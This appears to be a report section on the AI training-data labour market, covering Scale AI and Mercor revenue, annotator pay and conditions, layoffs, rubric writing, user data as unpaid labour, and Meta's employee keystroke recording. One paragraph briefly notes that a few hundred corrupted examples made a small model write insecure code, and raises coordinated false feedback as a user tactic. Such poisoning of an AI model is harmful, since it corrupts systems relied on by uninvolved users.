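Scale AI, which helped OpenAI find InstructGPT's annotators, used large pools of generalists to label images and text. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, estimates in *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* that Scale's annualised revenue had reached about $1.5 billion by the end of 2024. Annualised revenue is what a company would take in over a year at its latest rate of sales, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than the year's actual revenue.

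In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang. Rival AI companies had been sending Scale unreleased model outputs and plans, and the deal gave them a reason to stop. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year but pulled back. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scale is aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue in 2026, some of it from building AI systems for businesses and governments. *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) lists the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of War among Scale's customers.

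Mercor grew while Scale struggled. Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to recruit engineers, then switched to training data because AI developers kept asking them for professionals. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a long feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), recounts the company's history. The revenue figures below are estimates by Sacra. The pay figures come from Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, in Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*; from *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), a post on Mercor's engineering blog about its payment system; and from a New York Times article in The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

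| Date | Annualised revenue | Paid to contractors each day | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $1 million | | |
| End of 2024 | $34.6 million | | |
| October 2025 | | Over $1.5 million | Over 30,000 |
| End of 2025 | $760 million | | |
| May 2026 | | Over $2 million | Over 30,000 active each week |
| June 2026 | $2 billion | | |
| August 2026 | | Over $4 million | 30,000 |
| October 2026 | $3 billion | | |

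Mercor's actual revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 70% more than in all of 2025. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report on a Mercor financial document. Two-thirds of $614 million over 181 days is about $2.3 million a day, which fits the company's own figure for May.

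Some of Mercor's growth came from customers leaving Scale. But Mercor added nearly $3 billion in annualised revenue between the end of 2024 and October 2026, about twice Scale's estimated total at the start of that period, so customers changing supplier can't explain most of it. Another supplier, Surge AI, specialises in experts' preference judgements, according to 茄子.

Suppliers' revenue also leaves out what AI companies spend on human input from their own employees. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, employed its own annotators. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta was drafting some of its engineers to label data in June 2026.

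### Numbers of workers and rates of pay

The largest figures in this business count people who have signed up, many of whom may have no work:

| Organisation | Number | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for InstructGPT in 2022 | About 40 | Contractors who produced the training data |
| Google, in 2023 testimony | About 16,000 | Search raters around the world |
| xAI, September 2025 | Over 1,500, then just above 1,000 | Members of the annotation team's Slack channel |
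| Scale AI | Over 700,000 | Graduates whom Scale claims to have available |
| Mercor, November 2026 | Over five million | Experts in its "network" |
| Mercor, May 2026 | Over 30,000 | Contractors active each week |

*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes the five million people in Mercor's network as "getting paid" to train models. Split evenly among them, the $4 million a day that Mercor was paying in August would come to about 80 cents each per day. Only about 0.6% of them are active in a given week, so the five million are best read as people Mercor could call on.

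Mercor's daily payments to contractors rose from $1.5 million in October 2025 to $4 million in August 2026. If it had 30,000 active contractors in both months, their average pay rose from $350 a week to about $930. At a constant $50 an hour, their average working week would have risen from 7 hours to nearly 19. Mercor may also have raised its rates, hired from better-paid professions, or kept quoting a round number after its workforce had grown. It was spending more in every case, but total hours of paid work would have risen only if contractors worked longer or there were more of them.

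The best evidence on pay is the rates companies advertise. xAI offered annotators, whom it calls tutors, $45 to $100 an hour, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports that some professionals were earning $100 or more by November 2026. Advertised rates may overstate actual earnings, since nearly all the Mercor workers interviewed for the 凤凰网 feature said their pay fell as projects went on.

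Average pay could have risen since 2022 without anyone receiving a raise, if companies shifted hours toward higher-paid workers. For example, if a company pays generalists $20 an hour and lawyers $100, and lawyers' share of its hours grows from 10% to 50%, the average rises from $28 to $60 while both rates stay the same.

### From rating answers to writing rubrics

Models improved quickly at programming partly because a computer can run their code and check the result. Most professional work cannot be checked this way. Annotators can choose the better of two financial analyses, but chatbots trained on such choices became very good at sounding clever without being reliable enough for the job. AI companies therefore began paying professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a response.

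Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI agents, gives a good example of the kind of omission such a test has to catch. In the example, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. American homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify, but it didn't mention that she would lose the exclusion around the end of August 2027, which she would need to know if the sale fell through.

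A tax adviser might turn this into the following invented rubric, which gives an answer like the agent's 6 points out of 10:

| Criterion | Points available | Points scored |
|---|---|---|
| Says that both dates meet the residence rule | 3 | 3 |
| Warns that the exclusion ends around August 2027 | 4 | 0 |
| Explains which tax year each sale would fall in | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the $250,000 limit | 1 | 1 |

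A person or another model can then use the rubric to score new answers. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained might write 16 answers to Anna's question, and training would favour those that mention the deadline. The same rubric can be used to score thousands of answers, whereas a preference label covers only one pair. But writing a question, a model answer and a rubric can take several hours, compared with a couple of minutes for choosing between two answers.

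Anna's own reaction would be a poor substitute for the rubric, because she didn't know about the deadline either.

Rubric writing has created other kinds of paid work. Some people check the rubrics, and others write out the reasoning that leads to a good answer. AI companies often want only tasks that their current model fails, so workers also write "stumpers", requests designed to make it fail. In projects that Mercor calls world-building, teams of professionals spend days acting out the work of an invented business, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. They may produce a hundred or more emails, forecasts and meeting notes, which another team uses to write difficult tasks. Surge's tax tasks are similar, with 1,789 files across the records of 50 simulated clients.

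In a September 2025 interview, Foody said that Mercor was moving towards professional fields in which experts write the scoring rules, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits $500M ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025). Companies had started hiring for specialist knowledge before then. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) reports that in 2023 GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters to Google, began assembling a team of "super raters" with advanced degrees or experience in fields such as teaching and writing.

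The term "expert" has since come to cover almost any occupation. Data companies have advertised for chefs, archivists, private detectives and someone who could explain the humour of North American teenagers. They still buy routine work, such as marking to the millisecond when each speaker in a recording starts and stops. The shift towards expertise has therefore changed the mix of work, but generalists still do some of it.

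### Cuts among annotators

The best-known cuts came within about three months of each other in 2025. In July, Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and ended its work with 500 of its thousands of contractors, according to OODA Loop's *Scale AI to cut 14% of staff following Meta investment*. Jason Droege, then Scale's interim chief executive, told staff in a memo quoted by GovTech that the company had "ramped up" its generative AI capacity too quickly. He also cited changes in demand, after OpenAI and Google had reduced their business with Scale because of its ties to Meta, as Outlook Business reported.

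In August, GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 people who rated Google's AI products. Some raters feared they had been training their replacements. Others believed the company was punishing them for organising over pay and conditions, and two complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. GlobalLogic had hired its super raters to work on these same products, so the dismissals weren't simply a case of experts replacing generalists.

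xAI's cut fits that description better. On the evening of 12 September it told at least 500 annotators by email that they were losing their jobs, though it would pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. The email, quoted in The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025), announced a change of focus and added, "we no longer need most generalist AI tutor positions". The next day xAI said that it would increase its team of specialists tenfold, and it advertised for people in finance, medicine and science.

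The team had gained about 700 people since February. If few had left in that time, it had about 800 members in February, 1,500 before the cut and 1,000 after it. xAI may also have stopped recruiting specialists in June 2026, according to *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026), but that article appeared on a minor investment site and is not enough to confirm xAI's plans.

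In early December 2026 Scale cut more jobs, this time in the team that refines and tests models for leading AI companies. It confirmed that it had eliminated some roles, and a person familiar with the decision said there were dozens. A spokesperson said that Scale was restructuring the team to suit its customers' changing needs and would keep investing in the business. Faisal attributes the pressure on such suppliers partly to AI companies doing more of their data work themselves.

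The three rounds of layoffs in 2025 affected roughly 1,200 annotators and other contractors, about 4% of the number active on Mercor in a given week. But layoffs are a poor measure of lost work in a business that runs on short projects. When Mercor cancels a project, several hundred contractors can lose their income without anyone announcing a layoff.

### How total hours can rise while labels per task fall

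Total paid hours depend on three quantities:

paid hours = tasks trained × labels per task × hours per label

Suppose a company trains its model on 1,000 tasks, each a kind of work the model has to learn, such as advising somebody on the sale of a home. If each task needs 50 labels and a label takes six minutes, the company pays for 1,000 × 50 × 0.1 = 5,000 hours. User data and AI feedback then cut the labels per task from 50 to 10, while the company expands to 10,000 tasks. It now pays for 10,000 × 10 × 0.1 = 10,000 hours, twice as many as before.

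The number of tasks has to rise fivefold to keep total hours the same after an 80% fall in labels per task, and tenfold after a 90% fall. In the preceding section's hypothetical budget, the hours for one model fell by 51%, so a company that trained slightly more than two such models would need as many hours as it previously needed for one.

Rubrics also change the third quantity. If the 10 remaining labels for each task are rubrics that take an hour each, the total is 100,000 hours. Companies can also lower this number. For one retail specialist on Mercor, the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half, which cuts paid hours by 56% if the number of tasks stays the same.

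Spending on human input can rise while paid hours fall. If a company triples its spending but switches from people who cost $20 an hour to people who cost $100, it buys 40% fewer hours. Mercor's revenue is therefore strong evidence that spending has risen but weaker evidence that paid hours have, and it is no evidence that the people who did the older work still have that work.

### Whether user data caused any of this

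About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from developers of foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. Its main clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have some of the largest stores of user data in the world. They would have had little reason to buy so much expert work from Mercor if user data could replace it.

However, their spending doesn't rule out labour savings from user data, because they might have spent even more without it. Any savings would also be hard to see in Mercor's accounts, since Mercor mainly sells professional expertise, while users are best at supplying quick judgements about style.

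The layoffs are equally weak evidence that user data do replace annotators. Scale had hired too many people and lost major customers, GlobalLogic's raters were in a dispute over pay, and xAI wanted specialists. None of the employers publicly cited training on users' conversations as a reason, though they might have had reasons not to mention it. User data could have reduced xAI's need for generalists, but AI feedback could have done the same.

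To separate these effects, one would need the following for each model:

- the number of paid items of each type, such as preference pairs, rubrics and safety judgements, and the hours spent on each
- the hourly rates, so that a rise in price doesn't look like a rise in work
- the amount of user data and AI feedback used in training
- the work done by the company's own staff as well as by suppliers

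Changes in default settings would then offer a useful test. Anthropic began training on many more consumer chats in autumn 2025, and GitHub did the same with Copilot sessions in April 2026. Suppose a company that makes such a change had been buying 100,000 hours a year each of tone judgements, which users can supply, and tax checks, which they can't. The next year it buys 120,000 hours of tone judgements and 180,000 of tax checks. Its total has risen by 50%, but if tone judgements had grown as fast as tax checks, it would have bought another 60,000 hours of them. User data may have replaced those hours.

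AI feedback has probably also replaced more tone judgements than tax checks, which would make that estimate too high. A rival that used the same amount of AI feedback but didn't start training on chats would be a better comparison. The most reliable test would still be to train the same model with and without user data, and count the paid hours each version needed to reach the same standard. AI companies have the records and computers to do this.

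### Expansion in Asia and forecasts of demand

Investors expect demand to keep growing. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier. It plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is looking for customers there, including Chinese model developers, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Investors are also backing Chinese suppliers. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a company valued at $1 billion, about 33 times its $30 million in orders, so its investors were paying for future growth.

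US restrictions may limit the Asian business. *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026) says that Scale has turned down revenue by refusing to sell data to Chinese AI companies, and that two committees of the US House of Representatives want Congress to examine such sales. Scale sells to the American military and competes with Mercor, so it would benefit from a restriction. Mercor would lose potential customers under a ban, but Chinese developers could still hire experts through Chinese suppliers.

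Foody argues that better models increase the demand for specialised knowledge. The United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work that nobody has yet tested a model on, and every company has its own systems and standards. Businesses can now adapt an open model for a fraction of what a leading AI company spends, which gives Mercor many more potential customers. Foody also expects demand from work that takes an agent several days and requires ten or more software tools. He has an obvious interest in this forecast, but demand for labels on many thousands of tasks across those 800 occupations could outweigh a large fall in labels per task.

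Those who expect demand to shrink point to simulated environments with automatic scores, like the ones Cursor uses to train its coding model. Some researchers think these environments could replace human feedback for certain tasks. Mercor has prepared for this by buying Deeptune, which builds copies of business software for agents to practise on. People still have to decide what counts as success in a copied accounting program, but they may only have to do it once.

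Mercor also depends heavily on a few customers, who could bring the work in-house or stop buying. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and hadn't resumed it by July. Mercor expects foundation-model companies to supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, but it would have to find enough other customers.

Mercor's profit forecasts also imply that a smaller share of its revenue will go to contractors. Its gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) was about 33% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects 56% in 2030. If payments to contractors make up all the direct costs, their share would fall from 67% to 44%, and Mercor's revenue would have to grow by 52% to keep their total pay the same.

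The two sides disagree mainly about how broadly a model can apply what it learns. If training on Anna's sale teaches a model to look for deadlines in any tax question, one rubric can save the company from buying hundreds of others. But if it learns only about selling homes, the company will need new rubrics for inheritance, divorce and every other reason people consult a tax adviser. AI companies' current spending suggests they still find it worthwhile to buy training data task by task, but that spending could fall quickly once their models need fewer examples to learn a new kind of work.

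Even if models never learn to generalise that well, demand could fall after they have learned most of the tasks worth buying. A company doesn't need to pay for the same rubric twice unless something has changed. Some work would continue, because tax rules change, and Meta's reward models became outdated within weeks as its chatbot and users changed. But updating old rubrics would probably take far fewer hours than writing them.

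## Pay, working conditions and the unpaid contribution of users

AI companies are spending more on human input, but the people who supply it are not guaranteed a steady income. Some specialists earn $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), but even they can lose the work suddenly. Ordinary raters earn far less, and users usually earn nothing.

### Annotators in the United States

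*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) is a report on American annotators by the campaign group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA). Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 people who worked for 28 suppliers, and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 over a full year.

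| Condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Receive pay while waiting for tasks | 30% |
| Received no pay for training | 26% |
| Received no pay for tests to qualify for work | 53% |
| Have health insurance from the employer | 23% |
| Have at least one other job | 55% |
| Rely on public assistance | 25% |
| Have had a suspension | 31% |

About two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours earns $435 a week, but eight additional hours of unpaid waiting would lower their effective wage to $11.76 an hour ($435 / 37). Only 22 respondents had calculated their own hourly pay with waiting time included, and 73% of them believed their pay had fallen below the minimum wage at some point.

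Independent contractors had a median wage of $20.50, close to the $21 median for full-time employees. But 56% of contractors had trained without pay, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Contractors also have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime.

These figures may not be typical of American annotators. The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then found respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The union was also recruiting; in Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), its president called on data workers to join its fight. The researchers say that 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks for which they lack training, but only 46% said this happened at least weekly. Still, the survey is good evidence that unpaid waiting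 and testing occur at several large suppliers.

Many respondents wanted to keep these jobs, but with better pay and conditions. They valued working from home and setting their own hours, especially if they had an illness, a disability or a child to look after. One rater had left a campus job after catching COVID three times. A mother in Pennsylvania worked while her daughter played or slept, because she couldn't afford childcare. People like them may have no other job open to them, which also makes it harder to refuse bad terms.

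### How working conditions affect the labels

Poor conditions can also spoil the data AI companies pay for. Of the respondents with a target time for each task, more than half said it was often too short for accurate work. A rater at Telus, one of Google's suppliers, described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time, which gives the rater a reason to guess. A former worker on Outlier, another platform, had a reason to exaggerate minor failures, because the task allowed two hours to make a model misbehave and paid nothing if it didn't.

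Some of the human judgements that companies pay for come partly from a model. Andrew Lauzon, one of the "super raters" at Google's supplier GlobalLogic, said his instructions were to ask Gemini when he didn't know something, because independent research took too long. Google may therefore be paying human wages for AI feedback on its own model.

Companies that sell expert work forbid their contractors to use AI, but time pressure can make contractors break the rule. *You Could Be Next* (2026), Josh Dzieza's report for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a retail specialist who turned off the monitoring software after Mercor more than halved her target time. She then asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help her write questions that models couldn't answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. The questions Mercor's customer paid a professional to write would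 have reflected a chatbot's idea of what was difficult.

### Platform work in poorer countries

Much of the world's annotation takes place outside the United States. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, identified 30 suppliers that large technology companies use for data work. Twenty have their headquarters in the United States, but people in Asia, Africa and Latin America do much of the work, usually for lower wages.

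AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an Outlier worker in India who spent about five hours a day for three days comparing pairs of answers, the same kind of task that Outlier gives to Americans. It also quotes a 2022 study of platform workers in poorer countries, who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them (34%) unpaid. If such a worker earned $3 for each of the 14.8 paid hours, they would make $44.40 for 22.7 hours of work, or about $1.96 an hour. ICCR, an American coalition of shareholders, gives a similar figure for the lowest earnings on such platforms, about $2 an hour when unpaid time is counted.

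The American survey asked about waiting time in broad ranges, so the two studies don't show where people lose more time to waiting. But the gap between $2 and $15 an hour gives a supplier facing higher wages in one country a strong reason to recruit in another.

Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford, scores platforms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. In the round that TIME reported, no platform scored above five, and four, including Amazon Mechanical Turk, scored zero. Fairwork's researchers say that a ten would mean only that a company met the bare minimum. Some of the platforms, such as Freelancer, sell many kinds of online work, so their scores don't describe annotation alone.

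### A cancelled project at Mercor

Higher pay does not make the work secure. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce training data, most of whom appear under pseudonyms because they feared losing work. Katya, a former journalist who had lost her marketing work to AI, joined Mercor after an interview with a chatbot. She wrote requests, ideal answers and rubrics, and enjoyed the work, which she said was "like having a real job."

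Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on an apartment. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. Work on that project arrived in bursts and went to whoever answered first. A third project was much like the first, but the tasks were harder and paid $8 an hour less.

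A program called Insightful monitored the computer of another Mercor contractor, a television producer whom Dzieza calls Chris. It recorded his working time to the second and displayed a prompt to check whether he was working if he stopped typing for a few minutes. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. Chris had seen colleagues disappear after admitting that a task had taken too long, so he turned the program off while he read instructions and worked part of the time unpaid. Mercor's records would then show the tasks taking less time than they did, which could justify an even shorter target. Data companies say they need such software to count hours and to stop people from using AI.

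In November 2025 Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It then offered thousands of them the same work at $16 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. A supervisor wrote that Mercor wouldn't recruit in states with a minimum wage above $16, but that people there who were already on the project could continue.

A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that the company offers project work, which "can extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That is a fair response to people surprised that a project ended early, but it doesn't address the complaints of those who worked unpaid hours to meet a target.

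The instability comes partly from the way AI companies train their models. For example, a company may find that its model is weak at chemistry and ask a supplier for data. The supplier recruits chemists, delivers a batch, then waits while the company trains on it and checks the result. The company may then want harder questions, only organic chemistry, or nothing more. If the new tasks take longer than estimated, the supplier has to lower pay, demand faster work or accept less profit. Suppliers can keep contractors waiting without paying them, so contractors bear most of the risk.

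Some people do well from these arrangements. Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Others run out of questions that the models can't answer. One linguist had earned a steady income from writing rubrics for a year, but then found that models could answer nearly every question he invented. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one, and when the project ended, he went five months without work.

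### Lawsuits and organising

The main legal dispute is whether these workers are employees. By March 2026, Mercor faced three class actions filed in the previous six months, accusing it of wrongly treating workers as independent contractors. Surge AI and Scale AI had faced similar suits, and Scale was settling. If the workers win, they could claim the minimum wage, overtime and pay for time spent on compulsory training.

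California's general test presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show three things:

1. The company doesn't control how the person does the work. Software that times people to the second makes this harder to argue.
2. The work lies outside the company's usual business. Mercor sells training data, and its contractors produce it.
3. The person has an independent business of the same kind. The suits argue that Mercor's work is new and that people can do it only on the company's platform.

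The state exempts some freelance professionals, so a graphic designer and a video tagger might get different results. The companies' best argument is that contractors can choose their hours and refuse projects. That argument is weaker when a person who refuses a task may lose all future work. In one suit, a man says he accepted a project without knowing it involved recording sexually explicit scripts, and that he risked losing his account if he stopped.

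Organising has brought some gains. In 2023 Google's search raters won their first raise, from as little as $10 an hour to $14, with a promise of $15. In 2024 workers for Google's supplier Accenture negotiated a union contract that guarantees remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks of severance pay. These gains depended on a stable group of people with a known employer. Mercor's contractors often don't know whose model they are training. Their confidentiality agreements forbid them to discuss the work in detail, which makes it hard to prove their experience to the next employer. When Mercor's moderators deleted complaints from its Reddit forum, workers opened two forums of their own.

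Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, compares these workers with Uber drivers, but thinks the data workers are in some ways worse off. An Uber driver in Los Angeles has to work there, so the city or state can regulate the job, but a data company facing higher costs there can recruit somewhere else.

### Whether users are doing unpaid work

Unlike annotators, users have no wage to dispute. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, counts users' unpaid work as one of three hidden layers of data work, alongside the work of people who pretend to be AI systems and the exploitation of vulnerable workers.

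Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) make the economic case for paying users in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* Companies normally treat data as capital that they created by observing willing people. They argue that this ignores users' part in producing the data, and that as a result users have little reason to supply better data, the profits go to a few companies, and people fear automation more because they have no share in it. Treating data at least partly as labour could create a proper market for users' contributions. They expect resistance from dominant companies, which are major buyers of data and have benefited from getting it free.

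The museum employee who told a chatbot "No, I meant the 2024 figures" did a small part of an annotator's job. If the company trains on that correction, it gets for free what it might otherwise have paid for. However, the employee wrote the correction to get a better summary and would have done so without payment. A user who stops to choose between two responses at the company's request has a stronger claim to payment, since the choice mainly benefits the company.

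Payment might also produce worse data. If a company paid for every rating, some people would rate answers without reading them, and some would automate their ratings. The company would then have to pay annotators to check the ratings, as Meta did even with BlenderBot's unpaid feedback. It could avoid some of this by paying only for corrections that improve a model, but it would first have to identify them.

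One common reply is that users already receive a service in return. *Should we treat data as labor?*, a Brookings commentary by Arrieta-Ibarra's group, describes this as an exchange in kind and asks whether a better arrangement is possible. The reply is only partly convincing for chatbots. ChatGPT users who turn training off keep the service, so access doesn't depend on contributing data. Subscribers to Claude Pro or GitHub Copilot Pro who leave training on pay for the product and also contribute data. Gemini is closer to a real exchange, because users who refuse training lose their chat history.

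### What each user might receive

Another objection is that one person's data are worth very little. Klimes, who sympathises with the idea of data as labour, raises this problem in a critique of it. The payment depends mainly on the value one assumes for all the data together:

payment per user = share of the value paid to users × total value / number of contributors

Suppose 100 million people contribute, and the company pays them half of the value each year:

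| Assumed yearly value of the data | Payment per user |
|---|---|
| $115,000 | Less than a tenth of a cent |
| $100 million | $0.50 |
| $1 billion | $5 |
| $10 billion | $50 |

The lowest figure is based on treating user data as a replacement for annotators. In the invented labelling budget for one model, user data alone saved 2,300 hours, which would cost $115,000 at $50 an hour. The higher figures rest on the assumption that user data also make the product more attractive, bring in subscribers or supply knowledge the company couldn't buy. Nobody outside the companies can say which row is most accurate. A payment of 50 cents a year could cost more to send than it is worth.

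An equal payment would also be unfair to people who contribute more. A tax lawyer's correction of an unusual mistake may be worth more than a thousand thumbs-up. But to pay the lawyer more, the company would have to keep the correction linked to the lawyer, and de-identification is meant to break that link. Individual payments would therefore give companies a reason to hold more personal data for longer. A common fund, or a free service for everyone, would avoid this but would treat unequal contributions alike.

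The claim that one person adds little is true of nearly everyone, but it doesn't follow that users together add little. Suppose each tenfold increase in the number of contributors adds $125 million to the value of the data. From one contributor to 100 million there are eight such increases, so the total is

$125 million × log₁₀(100,000,000) = $1 billion

The average contribution is worth $10. But if a single user leaves, the total value falls by only about 54 cents, because the other 99,999,999 users supply nearly the same information. A user who bargains alone can't reasonably demand more than that, since the company would rather lose the data than pay more. If all the users bargained together, they could ask for up to $10 each.

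### Bargaining over data and withholding it

This gap between 54 cents and $10 is the economic case for collective bargaining over data. Users would authorise an organisation to negotiate for them, much as a union negotiates wages. It could ask for money, shorter storage of conversations, training turned off by default, or independent checks on how the company uses conversations. If the company refused, members would turn off training together.

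In Dzieza's article, the economist Daron Acemoglu makes a similar proposal for professionals. If each lawyer or designer sells data separately, a company can buy from whoever charges least, and the others lose their bargaining power. Acemoglu suggests that organisations like unions own the data collectively to prevent this. In the United States, such an organisation might violate antitrust law, which generally exempts employees who bargain together but may treat independent sellers who agree on a price as a cartel.

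Users can bargain for payment only if withholding their data would hurt the developer. Klimes notes that some supporters of payment have imagined "data strikes", but in the example above, a strike by half of all users would lower the value of the data by less than 4%, and a strike by 90% would lower it by 12.5%. To halve the value, all but 10,000 of the 100 million contributors would have to strike.

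The example's curve is invented, but Google likewise found that one part of its search ranking could do without about a third of its click data. If a random third of users stopped contributing to such a system, its results would probably not get noticeably worse, unless the strike also removed early signs of a sudden change in what people want.

A long strike by nearly all users could have more effect, because old conversations go out of date. Meta's AI characters, for example, kept people more active when trained on recent prompts instead of older ones. A strike might affect chatbots for office work less, since requests for summaries change more slowly than small talk.

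Some small groups of users may have disproportionate bargaining power because their data is hard to replace. If most speakers of a rare language opted out of having their conversations used for training, the company might have few other examples of how people use that language. The same applies to specialists whose corrections aren't available elsewhere. But a model that worked badly in a rare language would mainly harm the speakers who had opted out. The company could also hire some of them as annotators, so opting out might lead to paid work, though probably not for everyone who took part.

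Withholding is also slow, because it doesn't affect models that have already finished training. Users could do damage faster by coordinating to give false feedback, since a few hundred corrupt examples were enough to make the small model in Hillel's experiments write insecure code. But this would harm other users uninvolved in the dispute, so it is much harder to defend than withholding.

### Employees whose work becomes training data

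An employer can collect data that few users would volunteer. In April 2026, Meta began installing software on American employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some images of the screen, as Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune, citing Reuters. Meta's models were good at research and coding but did poorly at ordinary actions such as choosing from a dropdown menu. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, would provide examples of people performing these actions.

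Chatbot logs contain what people ask for but not how they use the rest of their computer. Paid annotators could record themselves doing office tasks, but they would have to act them out. Meta already had thousands of people doing real work, and paid them regardless of what it recorded.

Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, describes a future where agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. Meta was also cutting about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*. Employees therefore had reason to suspect that they were training their replacements. In the survey of American annotators, 36% believed that they were doing so.

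At first employees couldn't opt out of the programme. More than 1,800 eventually signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) reported that in early June Meta strengthened its privacy protections, let some staff request exemptions and allowed employees to pause the recording for 30 minutes. A pause helps only when an employee knows that something private is about to appear, so a colleague's unexpected message could still be recorded.

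Later that month, Meta suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the recorded data, including private conversations. The University of Georgia's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Meta had no sign of improper access. By mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any models on the recordings.

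Making the recording optional would be an improvement, but an employee's agreement may still not be free. An employee who refuses may worry about the next performance review or round of layoffs, even if no manager has made a threat, whereas a ChatGPT user who refuses training risks nothing. European regulators are generally sceptical of consent at work for this reason. The Next Web also reported that Meta's tool was collecting more data about EU employees than the company had acknowledged. This could happen whenever a European colleague's message appeared on an American employee's screen.

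American annotators have faced the same problem with disturbing material. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 70% said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 11% said they would lose their job if they refused. One worker at a GlobalLogic subcontractor said managers called a supposed consent form mandatory.

An employee's choice would mean little unless recording were off by default and managers could not know who had refused. The company would also need to promise not to use the recordings to assess anyone's performance, and let employees delete them before training begins. Extra pay would recognise that teaching a model is additional work, but it could also pressure people who need the money to agree. Even with these protections, each employee would decide alone. The Accenture workers who support Google's products instead bargained collectively,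 and their union contract prohibits software from monitoring their keystrokes and mouse movements.
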